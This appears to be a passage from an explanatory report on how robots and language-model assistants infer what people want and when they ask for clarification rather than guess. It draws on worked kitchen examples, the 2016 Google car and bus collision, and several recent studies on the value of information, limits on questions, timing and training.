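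A small error in the inferred reward can still do a lot of harm because, as Hong and colleagues point out, some environments amplify it. They therefore give no upper limit on how badly the machine might perform in a new environment, even though people usually infer a reward so that the machine can act in new environments.

### Mistaking a person who acts for one who teaches

A robot that can't be sure of its model of the human can at least choose the model that does less harm when wrong. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example, a robot that expected to be taught did worse than a literal robot when nobody was teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019) show in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that this is part of a general pattern.

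In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone who simply wants to get across is equally likely to use either, while someone who wants to teach the robot will walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. The person takes the pavement. If the robot initially thought grass was equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, a literal robot, which assumes the person just wants to get across, is now 2/3 sure that grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes the person is teaching is certain. That certainty is unjustified if the person only wanted to get across, but if the person was teaching, the literal robot should have been certain too.

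Milli and Dragan prove that in any game where the partners share one score, the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. A teaching person and a robot that expects teaching
2. A teaching person and a literal robot
3. A person who doesn't teach and a literal robot
4. A person who doesn't teach and a robot that expects teaching

The proof compares four pairings of human and robot. A teacher paired with a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as a teacher paired with a literal robot, which expects none, because the first robot is by definition the teacher's best partner. Teaching means acting in a way that helps a literal robot, so that robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who doesn't teach. Someone who doesn't teach does at least as well with a literal robot as with one that expects teaching, because the literal robot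 is by definition that person's best partner. Wrongly expecting teaching is therefore never better than wrongly expecting none.

The test used recordings of 60 people who had moved through a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route, and they also received whatever points the learner later earned. A robot had to work out from each route which colours were dangerous.

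As the theory predicts, wrongly expecting people to teach did significantly more harm than wrongly expecting them not to. But with people who were trying to teach, the robot designed to be taught did slightly worse than the literal robot, when it should have done better. That difference was not statistically significant, but even a tie would be a poor result for it.

Part of the explanation may be that people vary. Only 70% of the people asked to teach were described better by the teaching model than by the literal model. In a simulation with this mix, the robot that expected teaching fell to 90% accuracy, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. The robot that expected teaching would still have been more accurate after a fall of that size, so the real teachers must also have differed from the teaching model in ways that Milli and Dragan couldn't identify. They regard these unidentified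 differences as the best reason to prefer the literal robot.

A model that predicts people better doesn't necessarily lead to better inferences. Milli and Dragan tried a model that mixed the literal and teaching models. It predicted the teachers' routes much better, but the robot's inferences didn't improve. They also constructed a case in which better prediction leads to worse inference.

We can apply their numbers to the kitchen example. Over nine breakfasts, a person makes pancakes three times and muffins six times. For pancakes, they take out the pan first twice and milk first once. For muffins, they take out milk first twice and muffin cases first four times. An accurate human model gives a probability of 1/3 that the person takes out milk first for either recipe. An inaccurate one gives 1/3 for pancakes and 2/3 for muffins. If the robot starts each morning with a probability of 1/2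 for each recipe and sees the person take out milk first, the accurate model leaves its probability of muffins at 1/2. The inaccurate model raises it to 2/3, which matches how often the person was making muffins on those mornings (two out of three).

However, the inaccurate model does better here only because it makes up for a second mistake in the robot's starting probabilities, which did not reflect that muffins were twice as common as pancakes. If the robot had started at 2/3 for muffins, the accurate model would have left it at 2/3 as well. So the example is a reason to check a machine's inferences directly, as well as its predictions, but it doesn't show that accurate models are bad for inference.

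### The bus that did not slow down

On 14 February 2016, a Google self-driving test car hit the side of a bus in Mountain View, California. The car was in the right-hand lane of a wide road, preparing to turn right. According to the Los Angeles Times, in *Video shows Google self-driving car hitting bus in Silicon Valley* (2016), sandbags around a manhole blocked its way, so it had to move back towards the centre of the lane. It let a few cars pass while a bus came up from behind.

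Google reported to the state regulator that its self-driving car and the test driver both "believed the bus would slow" or let the car continue, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Google Self-Driving Car Hits Bus in California Crash* (2016). Three seconds later the car struck the bus, but nobody was hurt. Google accepted at least some of the responsibility, according to DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* (2016). Project head Chris Urmson said the car had detected and tracked the bus.

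The car detected the bus's position correctly but wrongly predicted what the bus driver would do. The test driver was there to catch such mistakes, but had seen the bus in the mirror and made the same prediction. Human supervisors are unlikely to catch an error when they make it themselves.

One crash can't show that the car's model of human drivers was bad. If bus drivers give way 95% of the time in a given situation, a prediction that they will do so is wrong about once in 20 times, even if the model is perfectly accurate. In that case, the mistake was to act on a prediction that was not certain enough. If a crash is 100 times as bad as waiting, the car should go only when it is more than 99% sure that the bus will give way. Small errors in the model then matter a great deal, because a car that is 99.5% sure when it should be 95% sure will go when it should wait.

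The car and the bus driver also had few ways to communicate. A car can't ask a bus driver a question in three seconds, but it can wait, or edge out slowly and see whether the bus brakes. Edging out makes the driver reveal whether they intend to yield, and the car can stop if they don't.

### Knowing what a partner is doing, and acting on it

A kitchen robot that brings a frying pan to someone making muffins may have inferred the wrong recipe. Or it may have corrected its inference but still be carrying out a plan based on the old one. The person gets the wrong pan either way, but a better model of the person would fix only the first problem.

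In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) study the second problem in cooking games based on Overcooked. Their agent uses a language model to choose jobs that take several steps, such as chopping or washing up. Separately, it uses inverse planning to estimate which job its partner is doing. When the partner does something very unlikely under this estimate, the agent drops its own job and uses the language model to make a new plan.

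The agent has to check whether an action contradicts its belief before it updates that belief. Suppose the kitchen robot is 90% sure the person is making pancakes, and is walking to the pan when the person takes out muffin cases. Someone making pancakes would do this with probability 0.02, which is low enough for the robot to detect a contradiction. If the robot updated first, it would become 62.5% sure of muffins. Someone making muffins takes out the cases with probability 0.3, so the robot would detect no contradiction and would keep walking to the pan, even though its belief was now roughly right.

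To avoid reacting to every odd movement, the agent interrupts itself only if its old estimate was confident and had been stable for a while, and it hasn't just replanned. Goel and colleagues compared it with ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent that doesn't revise its plans in this way.

| Kitchen layout | Correct about partner's job: ProAgent | New agent | Chose an unhelpful job although correct: ProAgent | New agent |
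|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 78% | 79% | 41% | 20% |
| Ring | 71% | 71% | 38% | 28% |
| Forced Coordination | 60% | 61% | 47% | 42% |

The two agents were about equally good at inferring what their partner was doing, and differed mainly in how often they used that inference. Goel and colleagues define this rate of use in two ways, as a share of all decisions and as a share of decisions made with a correct estimate. The comparison holds under either definition because the two agents' accuracy is nearly the same.

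They also tested the two uses of the belief separately. In the open layout with partners who favoured plating and washing, the full agent scored 1,533 on average. An agent that used the belief only to decide when to replan scored 1,405, and one that only passed it to the language model as background scored 1,190. ProAgent scored 732. Scores varied a lot from game to game, with standard deviations above 400 for the first three agents, so the gap between 1,405 and 1,190 could partly be due to chance. The pattern was the same in most of the other settings.

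Replanning more often also worked. An agent that replanned every ten steps scored 1,490 in the same setting, and one that let a second language model decide when to replan scored 1,480. But these agents replanned 43 and 119 times per game, compared with twice for the new agent. The contradiction test is therefore best seen as a way to reduce replanning. In at least one setting, the agent that replanned every ten steps clearly scored higher than the new agent.

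The new agent barely helped in Forced Coordination, where every language-model agent scored close to zero. Agents trained on the game by reinforcement learning also outscored the new agent in most settings, so good timing can't make up for weak plans. The partners were programs with fixed preferences, so nobody knows yet how well the test works with a person who hesitates or changes their mind.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures the same gap with 300 tasks in a simulated house, where several copies of a language model control agents with different private information and limited messages. In a simple case, one agent puts a bowl on a table in a room that another can't enter, and the other has to know that the bowl is there. The researchers score whether the agents complete the task, and at the end they ask each agent what another agent knows. They keep only tasks that agents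 can complete when everyone has all the information, so that failures don't come from clumsy movement.

On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven models tested completed any task in all three attempts, although on average they answered 45.0% of the questions about their partners' knowledge correctly. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because completing a task three times in a row is a stricter standard than answering one question correctly. The table gives the average over single attempts for four of the models.

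| Model | Standard tasks completed | Questions answered | Hard tasks completed | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the standard tasks, both Gemini models acted successfully more often than they answered correctly. The expected gap, with more correct answers than successful actions, is large mainly on the hard tasks. Low completion rates are unsurprising there, because those tasks were built largely from examples that leading models had already failed. The questions also come at the end, when an agent may have learned things it didn't know when it had to act.

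The reasons for the failures are probably more useful than the scores. Juneja and colleagues examined a sample of the failures and traced 93% of them to coordination problems, such as withholding information a partner needed, ignoring what a partner couldn't do, or using limited messages on the wrong things. Many of these are failures to communicate. An agent that knows its partner can't see the bowl knows enough to decide that a message is worth sending.

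Smaller models have trouble even when they don't need to infer anything. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) presents a benchmark in which one agent knows which of two boxes contains money and has to guide another agent to it or mislead it. The first agent can move, look, change its facial expression and, every third round, speak. The researchers ran 200 trials with each of 13 models. Most models that could process images did not consistently point to one box through their movement and gaze. When they did, their partners, which ran on the same kind of model, failed to follow. Telling the first agent to consider what its partner would believe made no reliable difference.

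Yan and colleagues left out closed models and any with more than 15 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the most capable systems. A hybrid program succeeded in every condition, which proves that the task is possible, but it relied on a component that the researchers had designed by hand for reasoning about beliefs.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

If the person takes out a waffle iron, and the robot's model gives this a probability of 0.01 for both pancakes and muffins, the robot's belief about which one the person is making doesn't change. But such a low probability for both recipes suggests the person may be making something else. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that robots that track their uncertainty consider which goal on their list is correct, but not whether any of them is.

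The robot can consider this too if it adds the possibility that its model doesn't apply. Suppose it gives that possibility a starting probability of 10% and assumes that the person would in that case be equally likely to take any of ten actions. The waffle iron is ten times as likely under this explanation as under either recipe, so the probability that the model doesn't apply rises from 10% to about 53%. A second action that fits neither recipe would raise it to about 92%, and the robot should then stop fetching things for pancakes or muffins.

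Bobu and colleagues studied people who correct a robot arm by pushing it. A person might push the arm sideways to keep a pan away from a child, when the robot's model includes only speed and height. A standard robot would infer whichever combination of speed and height came closest to explaining the push, and so learn something the person never meant to teach. Their robot estimates how rational the push would be for the goals it knows. If the push looks irrational, the robot lowers β, the rationality parameter in the Boltzmann model. Bobu and colleagues say this reduces unintended learning while keeping most of the accuracy when the push does fit a known goal. They also confirmed the reduction in a study with people and a physical robot arm.

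Lowering β can lead the robot to ask a question that overconfidence had kept it from asking. With the values from the earlier milk example, the robot's belief in pancakes rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when β is 1, but only to 0.54 when β is 0.2. At 0.54, a perfect answer is worth about 6.9 to the robot, more than the 6 it loses by asking, so it asks.

The method has two weaknesses. A low β makes the robot learn less from every action, including those that fit its model. The robot also can't determine from β why the person's behaviour looks strange. They may want something that isn't on the list, or they may be tired and clumsy, and the robot should respond differently in each case.

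The method also works only if the person's behaviour surprises the robot, and some wrong models never lead to surprises. In the misspecified kitchen, for example, the robot expects people to fetch milk 60% of the time, averaged over the two recipes, and they do. Its error is in how it connects milk to the recipe, so watching more breakfasts won't reveal the error unless the robot knows which recipe the person was making.

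The robot could learn this by checking what comes out of the oven, or by asking now and then even when asking doesn't seem worthwhile. After milk, it expects about 10 of every 30 people it asks to answer "muffins". If about 15 do, it has fairly good evidence that its model is wrong. Each of these questions seems to lose 1 point because the robot's usual calculation counts only the current breakfast, but a corrected model improves every later breakfast by 1.5 points.

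Checking the inference against what the person cooks can also mislead the robot, because people adapt. Someone who planned to make muffins may see the frying pan on the counter and settle for pancakes. The robot would then count its inference as correct and become more confident in a wrong model.

### Limiting the damage

Since a robot can't count on noticing every error, it also makes sense to choose actions that do little harm if the inference is wrong. Putting the frying pan on the counter is easier to undo than pouring the batter into it.

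Suppose the robot can quickly swap a wrong tool for the right one, so that a wrong fetch is worth 4 instead of −5. A perfect answer is now worth 2 under the robot's wrong belief and 3 under the correct one, so the error in its calculation has shrunk from 2.5 to 1. If asking subtracts 6, fetching the pan is the better choice under either belief. The robot doesn't need to know what is wrong with its model to benefit. But some actions are reversible only for a while. In Mountain View, the car could have stopped only until it was in front of the bus. Fetching a pan can also change what the person does, even if the pan is easy to put back, as the last example showed.

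The robot can also announce what it is about to do, for example "I'm getting the frying pan." This takes less of the person's attention than a question, because they need to reply only if the robot has chosen the wrong tool. Suppose the announcement carries a penalty of 1, and the person corrects 80% of wrong fetches in time for the robot to get the other tool.

| What the robot does | By the robot's belief of 2/3 | By the correct belief of 1/2 |
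|---|---|---|
| Fetches the pan without speaking | 5 | 2.5 |
| Asks, at a cost of 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Announces the pan, then fetches it | 8 | 7.5 |

Announcing is the robot's best choice under either belief, so its wrong model doesn't harm its decision here. But if the person is too busy to listen closely and corrects only 10% of wrong fetches, the drawbacks of announcing outweigh the benefits.

A robot that is overconfident enough will also skip the announcement. With these numbers, it stops announcing once it is more than about 92% sure, and four cartons of milk would make it 94% sure. A designer can prevent this by requiring the robot to confirm any action it can't undo, however sure it is. The person will then hear some unnecessary announcements, and the rule protects them only from actions the designer has correctly identified as irreversible.

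## Do language-model assistants ask or guess?

A language-model assistant tidying a folder can delete a file as irreversibly as a robot can pour batter into a pan. Both have to work out what their partner wants, but the assistant's partner is a user at a keyboard whom it usually can't see.

### What a user's behaviour consists of

The request itself is behaviour, because the user chose those words over others. The assistant may also have access to the user's earlier choices, such as the flights they booked, and to their files and edits. Corrections are especially useful because they can reveal preferences the user might never have thought to mention, as when a user changes "color" to "colour" in a draft.

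Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to analyse about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In about 70% of sessions, the model found enough evidence to guess the user's occupation from traces such as file names, documents and vocabulary. It also rated how well users knew the subject, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and who corrected whom. Anthropic compared these judgements with another model's and with automatic records of the sessions, which is weaker evidence of their accuracy than asking the users would be.

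A language-model assistant gets much less evidence from its user's behaviour while it works than a robot does. A kitchen robot sees new movements several times a second. In a typical Claude Code session, the user sends about four prompts, and each leads to about ten actions by Claude. If a user asks an assistant to delete the old drafts and it can't tell which ones count as old, the user will probably do nothing more until the assistant acts, whereas a cook will eventually reach for the pan or the tin. Watching for longer is often a robot's easiest option, but it doesn't help the assistant.

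The assistant can partly make up for this by reading files, which takes none of the user's attention. But a folder shows the results of someone's actions without their order or the reasons for them, and those actions may have been a colleague's rather than the user's.

Silence is harder to interpret too. Hoegerman and colleagues' robot could treat a person's inaction as agreement only if the person had seen the screen. In a February 2026 Anthropic study, reported by CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, new users let Claude Code take every action without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Users who work this way may not have read the steps they didn't correct.

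### Calculating what a question is worth

An assistant can decide whether to ask by using the same value-of-information rule as the kitchen robot. Getting the probabilities is the hard part, because nobody can write a model of the user for every possible request. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had the language model supply these probabilities.

The model assigns a probability to each goal the user might have. It then proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, predicts how a user with each goal would reply, and estimates how each possible reply would change the probabilities. The method calculates the expected gain from each question, subtracts a penalty for asking, and picks the question with the highest result. If no result is positive, the assistant acts without asking.

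Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. In the first, the model asked yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 animals, for 1 point. In the second, it had to diagnose one of 15 conditions, for 10 points. In the third, the model saw which flight a customer had picked in each of five rounds and had to predict the next pick, but it could first ask about the customer's preferences. The fourth used WebShop, a simulated online shop, with details removed from the customers' requests.

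Two games illustrate how the stakes affect the number of questions. The model lost 0.05 points for each question it asked. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, although it was only 55% sure. Under a rule to continue until it was 90% sure, it would have asked 17. In the diagnosis game, it was 90% sure of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, but that was wrong. Under the 90% rule, it would have stopped there. However, it estimated that another question was still worth 0.70 points, so it continued and reached the right diagnosis, constipation, after 13 questions.

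The method equalled or beat the best alternative in 18 of the 20 conditions tested. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model was confident enough. Dong and colleagues tried several settings of each and compared their method with whichever did best. This is a demanding standard because a designer wouldn't know the best setting in advance.

These are the scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the two guessing games combined:

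| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The largest gain that Dong and colleagues report is 1.36 points, at a cost of 0.05. However, their detailed results for the same model, games and cost show a gain of only 0.26 (4.05 for the rule and 3.79 for the best alternative), and they don't explain the discrepancy. They also seem to count narrow losses as draws in their total of 18. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, for example, the rule scored 14.14, while always asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.40.

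### Can we trust the model's probabilities?

In the last row of the table, the best alternative was never to ask. With accurate probabilities, the value-of-information rule does at least as well on average, because it asks a question only when the expected gain is greater than the penalty for asking. Its score of −0.96 therefore suggests that the model overestimated the value of the answers.

Dong and colleagues compared the probability the model gave its leading candidate with how often that candidate was right. The two matched reasonably well for animals and less well for diagnoses. But the rule also depends on the model's predictions of how its probabilities would change, which this check doesn't cover. The method prompts the model to estimate these changes instead of calculating them with Bayes' rule, and the estimates may contradict each other.

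Suppose a kitchen assistant gives pancakes a probability of 2/3. It considers asking a question and expects the answer to be "yes" half the time. It estimates that it would then be 90% sure of pancakes after "yes" and 70% sure after "no". These estimates are inconsistent because both are above 2/3, and a consistent reasoner can't expect to become surer of pancakes whatever the answer. With the earlier values of 10 for the right tool and −5 for the wrong one, the formula gives an expected result of 8.5 after "yes" and 5.5 after "no", an average of 7. Fetching the pan immediately is worth 5, so the question appears to be worth 2. Its real value is zero, because the assistant would fetch the pan after either answer.

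*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) adapted Dong and colleagues' rule to customer service and found more direct evidence of a problem. Three GPT models estimated how much each question would raise the probability of their leading interpretation of the request. The typical estimate for the best question was 45 percentage points, which seems optimistic. Among the questions that passed the test, these estimates had no correlation with another language model's ratings of how useful the questions were.

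This adaptation measured how much more certain the assistant expected to become, whereas the original method measures how much better it expects the result to be, so Zhang and colleagues don't present the adaptation as a test of the original. Still, both sets of results suggest that a system can misjudge the value of asking a question. The robot in the previous section undervalued a question because its model of the human was wrong, and these language models seem to have overvalued theirs.

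### Asking less, and asking better

Zhang and colleagues' main experiment used a simpler control they call an interruption budget, which is a fixed limit on the number of questions. Eight language models handled 382 tasks in four customer-service domains: retail, airlines, telecoms and an online shop. Another language model played the customer and gave details only when asked. Exchanges that company policy required, such as identity checks, didn't count towards the limit.

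To measure the burden on the customer, they gave every question a cost:

cost of a question = 1 + reading effort + avoidability

A language model acting as judge sets the last two terms, each between 0 and 1. Avoidability is high if the customer has already given the answer or the assistant could look it up. The total penalty for a question that scores 16 out of 20 for readability and 8 out of 10 for value is 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4.

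Two people then compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, and 75% of the time they found the one with the higher cost more tiring. The length of the questions predicted their choices hardly better than chance. Conversations were tiring mostly because their questions weren't worth asking. However, the two people only read the conversations and had no task of their own to complete.

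With no limit, the models asked 2.84 questions per task and scored 49.4 points out of 100 on average.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the score kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The third column makes the limits look better than they are, because models that asked nothing already scored about 35. A limit of one question keeps 86% of the score but loses half of what the questions had added. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the customer minds being asked. Questions beyond the third added about 1.8 points per unit of burden on the customer, so a limit of three suits customers who would give up more than 1.8 points to avoid one unit. Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%.

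Zhang and colleagues measure how well an assistant asks by how much it gains from a given amount of the customer's attention. On the telecoms tasks with no limit on asking, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked nothing, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. Across the four domains, Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as many points per unit of attention as any other model, so a higher limit made the most sense for them.

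Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve the questions themselves. Before asking a question, the model checked it against a record of everything the customer had said and what its searches had found, then approved, replaced or dropped it. With the same limits, this reduced the demand on the customer's attention by another 13%. The check removed 20% of the questions the judge rated worst and only 5% of those it rated best. When the model checked its questions without the record, it dropped good and bad ones alike.

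The judge rated the questions that remained after the check against the record as better, but they didn't earn detectably more points for the same attention. In the online shop, the check also led the model to mistake a range of options on a product page for the customer's known preferences and drop questions it should have asked. Each customer there had about seven unstated requirements, and even with no limit the models discovered only 31% of them, so asking too many questions wasn't the main problem.

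All these figures depend on how the simulated customer behaves. In one comparison, where GPT-6 Astra could ask a single question, adding the check raised its score by 11.7 points when the customer gave only the information the model asked for. Under the benchmarks' original instructions, the check lowered the score by 2.5 points. Nobody knows which kind of customer is more realistic.

### When a late answer still helps

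An assistant on a long task can also ask at the wrong time. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters.

To measure the effect of timing alone, Gulati and colleagues stopped their agents from asking questions. They used 84 tasks whose instructions lacked something, such as the goal or the data source (which they call the input). A message supplied the missing information, as if the user had just remembered it, after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the agent normally needed. They tested four models in more than 6,000 runs. For two of the three benchmarks, the table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

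| Benchmark and missing information | From the start | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: goal | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use: input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Code repair: goal | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Code repair: input | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal at the 10% point was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by the 30% point most of the benefit was gone. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point is the first or second action. In practice, an agent on such tasks has to establish the goal before it starts. The drop is based on a small sample, with 14 successes out of 18 at the 10% point and 9 out of 18 at the 30% point.

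A missing input did less harm at first, perhaps because the agent could find some of the data itself by exploring. In Gulati and colleagues' results for code repair, even an answer 90% of the way through the task was clearly better than no answer, whether the agent lacked the goal or the input. Their conclusion that a clarification after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than none at all therefore doesn't hold as a general rule. Late answers may still have helped in code repair because code is fairly easy to change after a wrong start.

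The third benchmark simulates office work, and its tasks were so hard that the agents seldom succeeded even with full instructions. Gulati and colleagues used it for 300 further sessions in which three models could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On the tool-use tasks, both points would have been far too late to ask about the goal. But on the office tasks, learning the goal earlier had no reliable effect, so the agents may have lost little by asking late. Newer models have since replaced all three and may behave differently.

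The experiment also leaves out a disadvantage of asking early. A real agent that asks before looking around will sometimes ask the user for information it would soon have found in the files. In the experiment, answering took the user no effort, and each answer supplied exactly what was missing.

### Training a model to ask

Language models learn mainly to answer questions, so a developer may have to train them to ask good ones. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (1.7 billion parameters) to work beside a larger agent. After each of the agent's actions, the small model looks at the result and either asks the user a question or stays silent.

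In training, the small model earns a reward for each question according to how much the exchange raises the probability it gives to the user's true goal:

reward = log P(true goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(true goal | conversation)

The method averages these logarithms over the words that describe the goal, so that long descriptions don't distort the reward. Suppose the person in the kitchen is making muffins and the model assigns this goal a probability of 1/3. A question whose answer raises the probability to 0.9 earns a reward of ln(0.9) − ln(1/3), or about 0.99. Asking whether the person needs a whisk leaves the probability at 1/3 and earns 0, the same as asking nothing. A confusing exchange can earn a negative reward.

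For this to work, the simulated user had to avoid revealing the goal in reply to vague questions, because otherwise the model would learn to ask them. Deng and colleagues' simulated user gave information only when the question was specific and relevant.

They trained the small model on retail tasks and tested it on new retail tasks and on airline tasks, with five different agents.

| Who asked the questions | Average success | Questions per task | Total steps |
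|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 23.6% | 0 | 24.6 |
| An untrained model with 8 billion parameters | 23.0% | 2.6 | 25.6 |
| The trained small model | 27.3% | 1.2 | 24.9 |

The trained model asked less than half as many questions as the larger one, and the agents did better with it. Most of the improvement came from the airline tasks, where the success rate rose by 5.4 percentage points. There were only 50 airline tasks, so this is two or three more successes per agent.

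The agents' weaknesses limited how much asking questions could help. One agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions, 17.8% with the trained model's questions, and 18% with full instructions. The questions therefore recovered nearly all of the success lost to vague instructions, but the agent still failed on more than 80% of tasks.

When Deng and colleagues instead rewarded the small model for questions that a language model rated highly, success on the airline tasks fell to 8%, below the 14.3% with no questions. This result is a reason for some caution about Zhang and colleagues' ratings, although they checked their judge against people. Rewarding the change in probability needs no judge, but it requires the user's true goal during training, which developers seldom know for real users.

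### What happens with real users

The experiments on budgets, timing and training used simulated users. Anthropic's usage figures come from real people, but nobody assigned them to agents that ask more or less often, so the figures can't be used to measure the effect of asking.

In the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to figures from Cosmic, a software company. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that Claude offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops, gathered diagnostic information in 21%, and clarified a vague request in 13%. It also reports that users' most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context. In some of those cases, Claude had probably guessed when it should have asked.

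At Anthropic, the average number of user interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, according to the text of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) in The Greek Courier. Better guesses about what users want could explain the drop in interventions, but so could better programming or clearer requests.

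The larger analysis of 400,000 sessions found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for users with more expertise, compared with 5 for novices. Anthropic could verify success in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users of at least intermediate expertise. One possible reason is that a precise request leaves the assistant with fewer questions to ask. The comparison can't establish this, because the model classified users' expertise partly by how precise they were.

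Developers' published guidance doesn't specify how often an agent should ask. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. It says the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask "as appropriate". This follows the same principle as the value of information, but leaves the assistant to judge when a question is worth the interruption. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) warns that agents with less oversight have more room to misread what users want, but also holds that agents must work autonomously to be useful.

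### Reasons to guess and reasons to ask

Guessing from context often works. In the customer-service tasks, the models earned about 70% of their unlimited score without asking anything. Asking a question can also delay the work much longer than it would in a kitchen, because the user may be away. Some preferences are easier to recognise than to describe. A user who can't explain what tone they want in a letter can usually tell that a draft is too stiff, so a quick draft may reveal more about what they want than a question would.

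This argument is strongest when a wrong guess is easy to see and undo. A cook, for example, notices the wrong pan at once. But Claude Code writes about 2,400 words of output per turn on average, and a wrong assumption in the middle may go unnoticed until it causes trouble. Checking for it also takes attention. Zhang and colleagues' measure counts every question against the assistant but leaves out the time a customer spends checking its guesses, so it probably makes not asking look better than it is.

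Asking is most clearly better than guessing when only the user has the information and the rest of the work depends on it. A shopping assistant, for example, can't learn the most a customer is willing to pay by reading more. An assistant that guesses anyway can at least make its guess easy to find. Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists stating assumptions as well as asking questions as one of the Spec's defaults. A first line such as "I've assumed you mean fiscal quarters" works like the robot's announcement that it is getting the frying pan.
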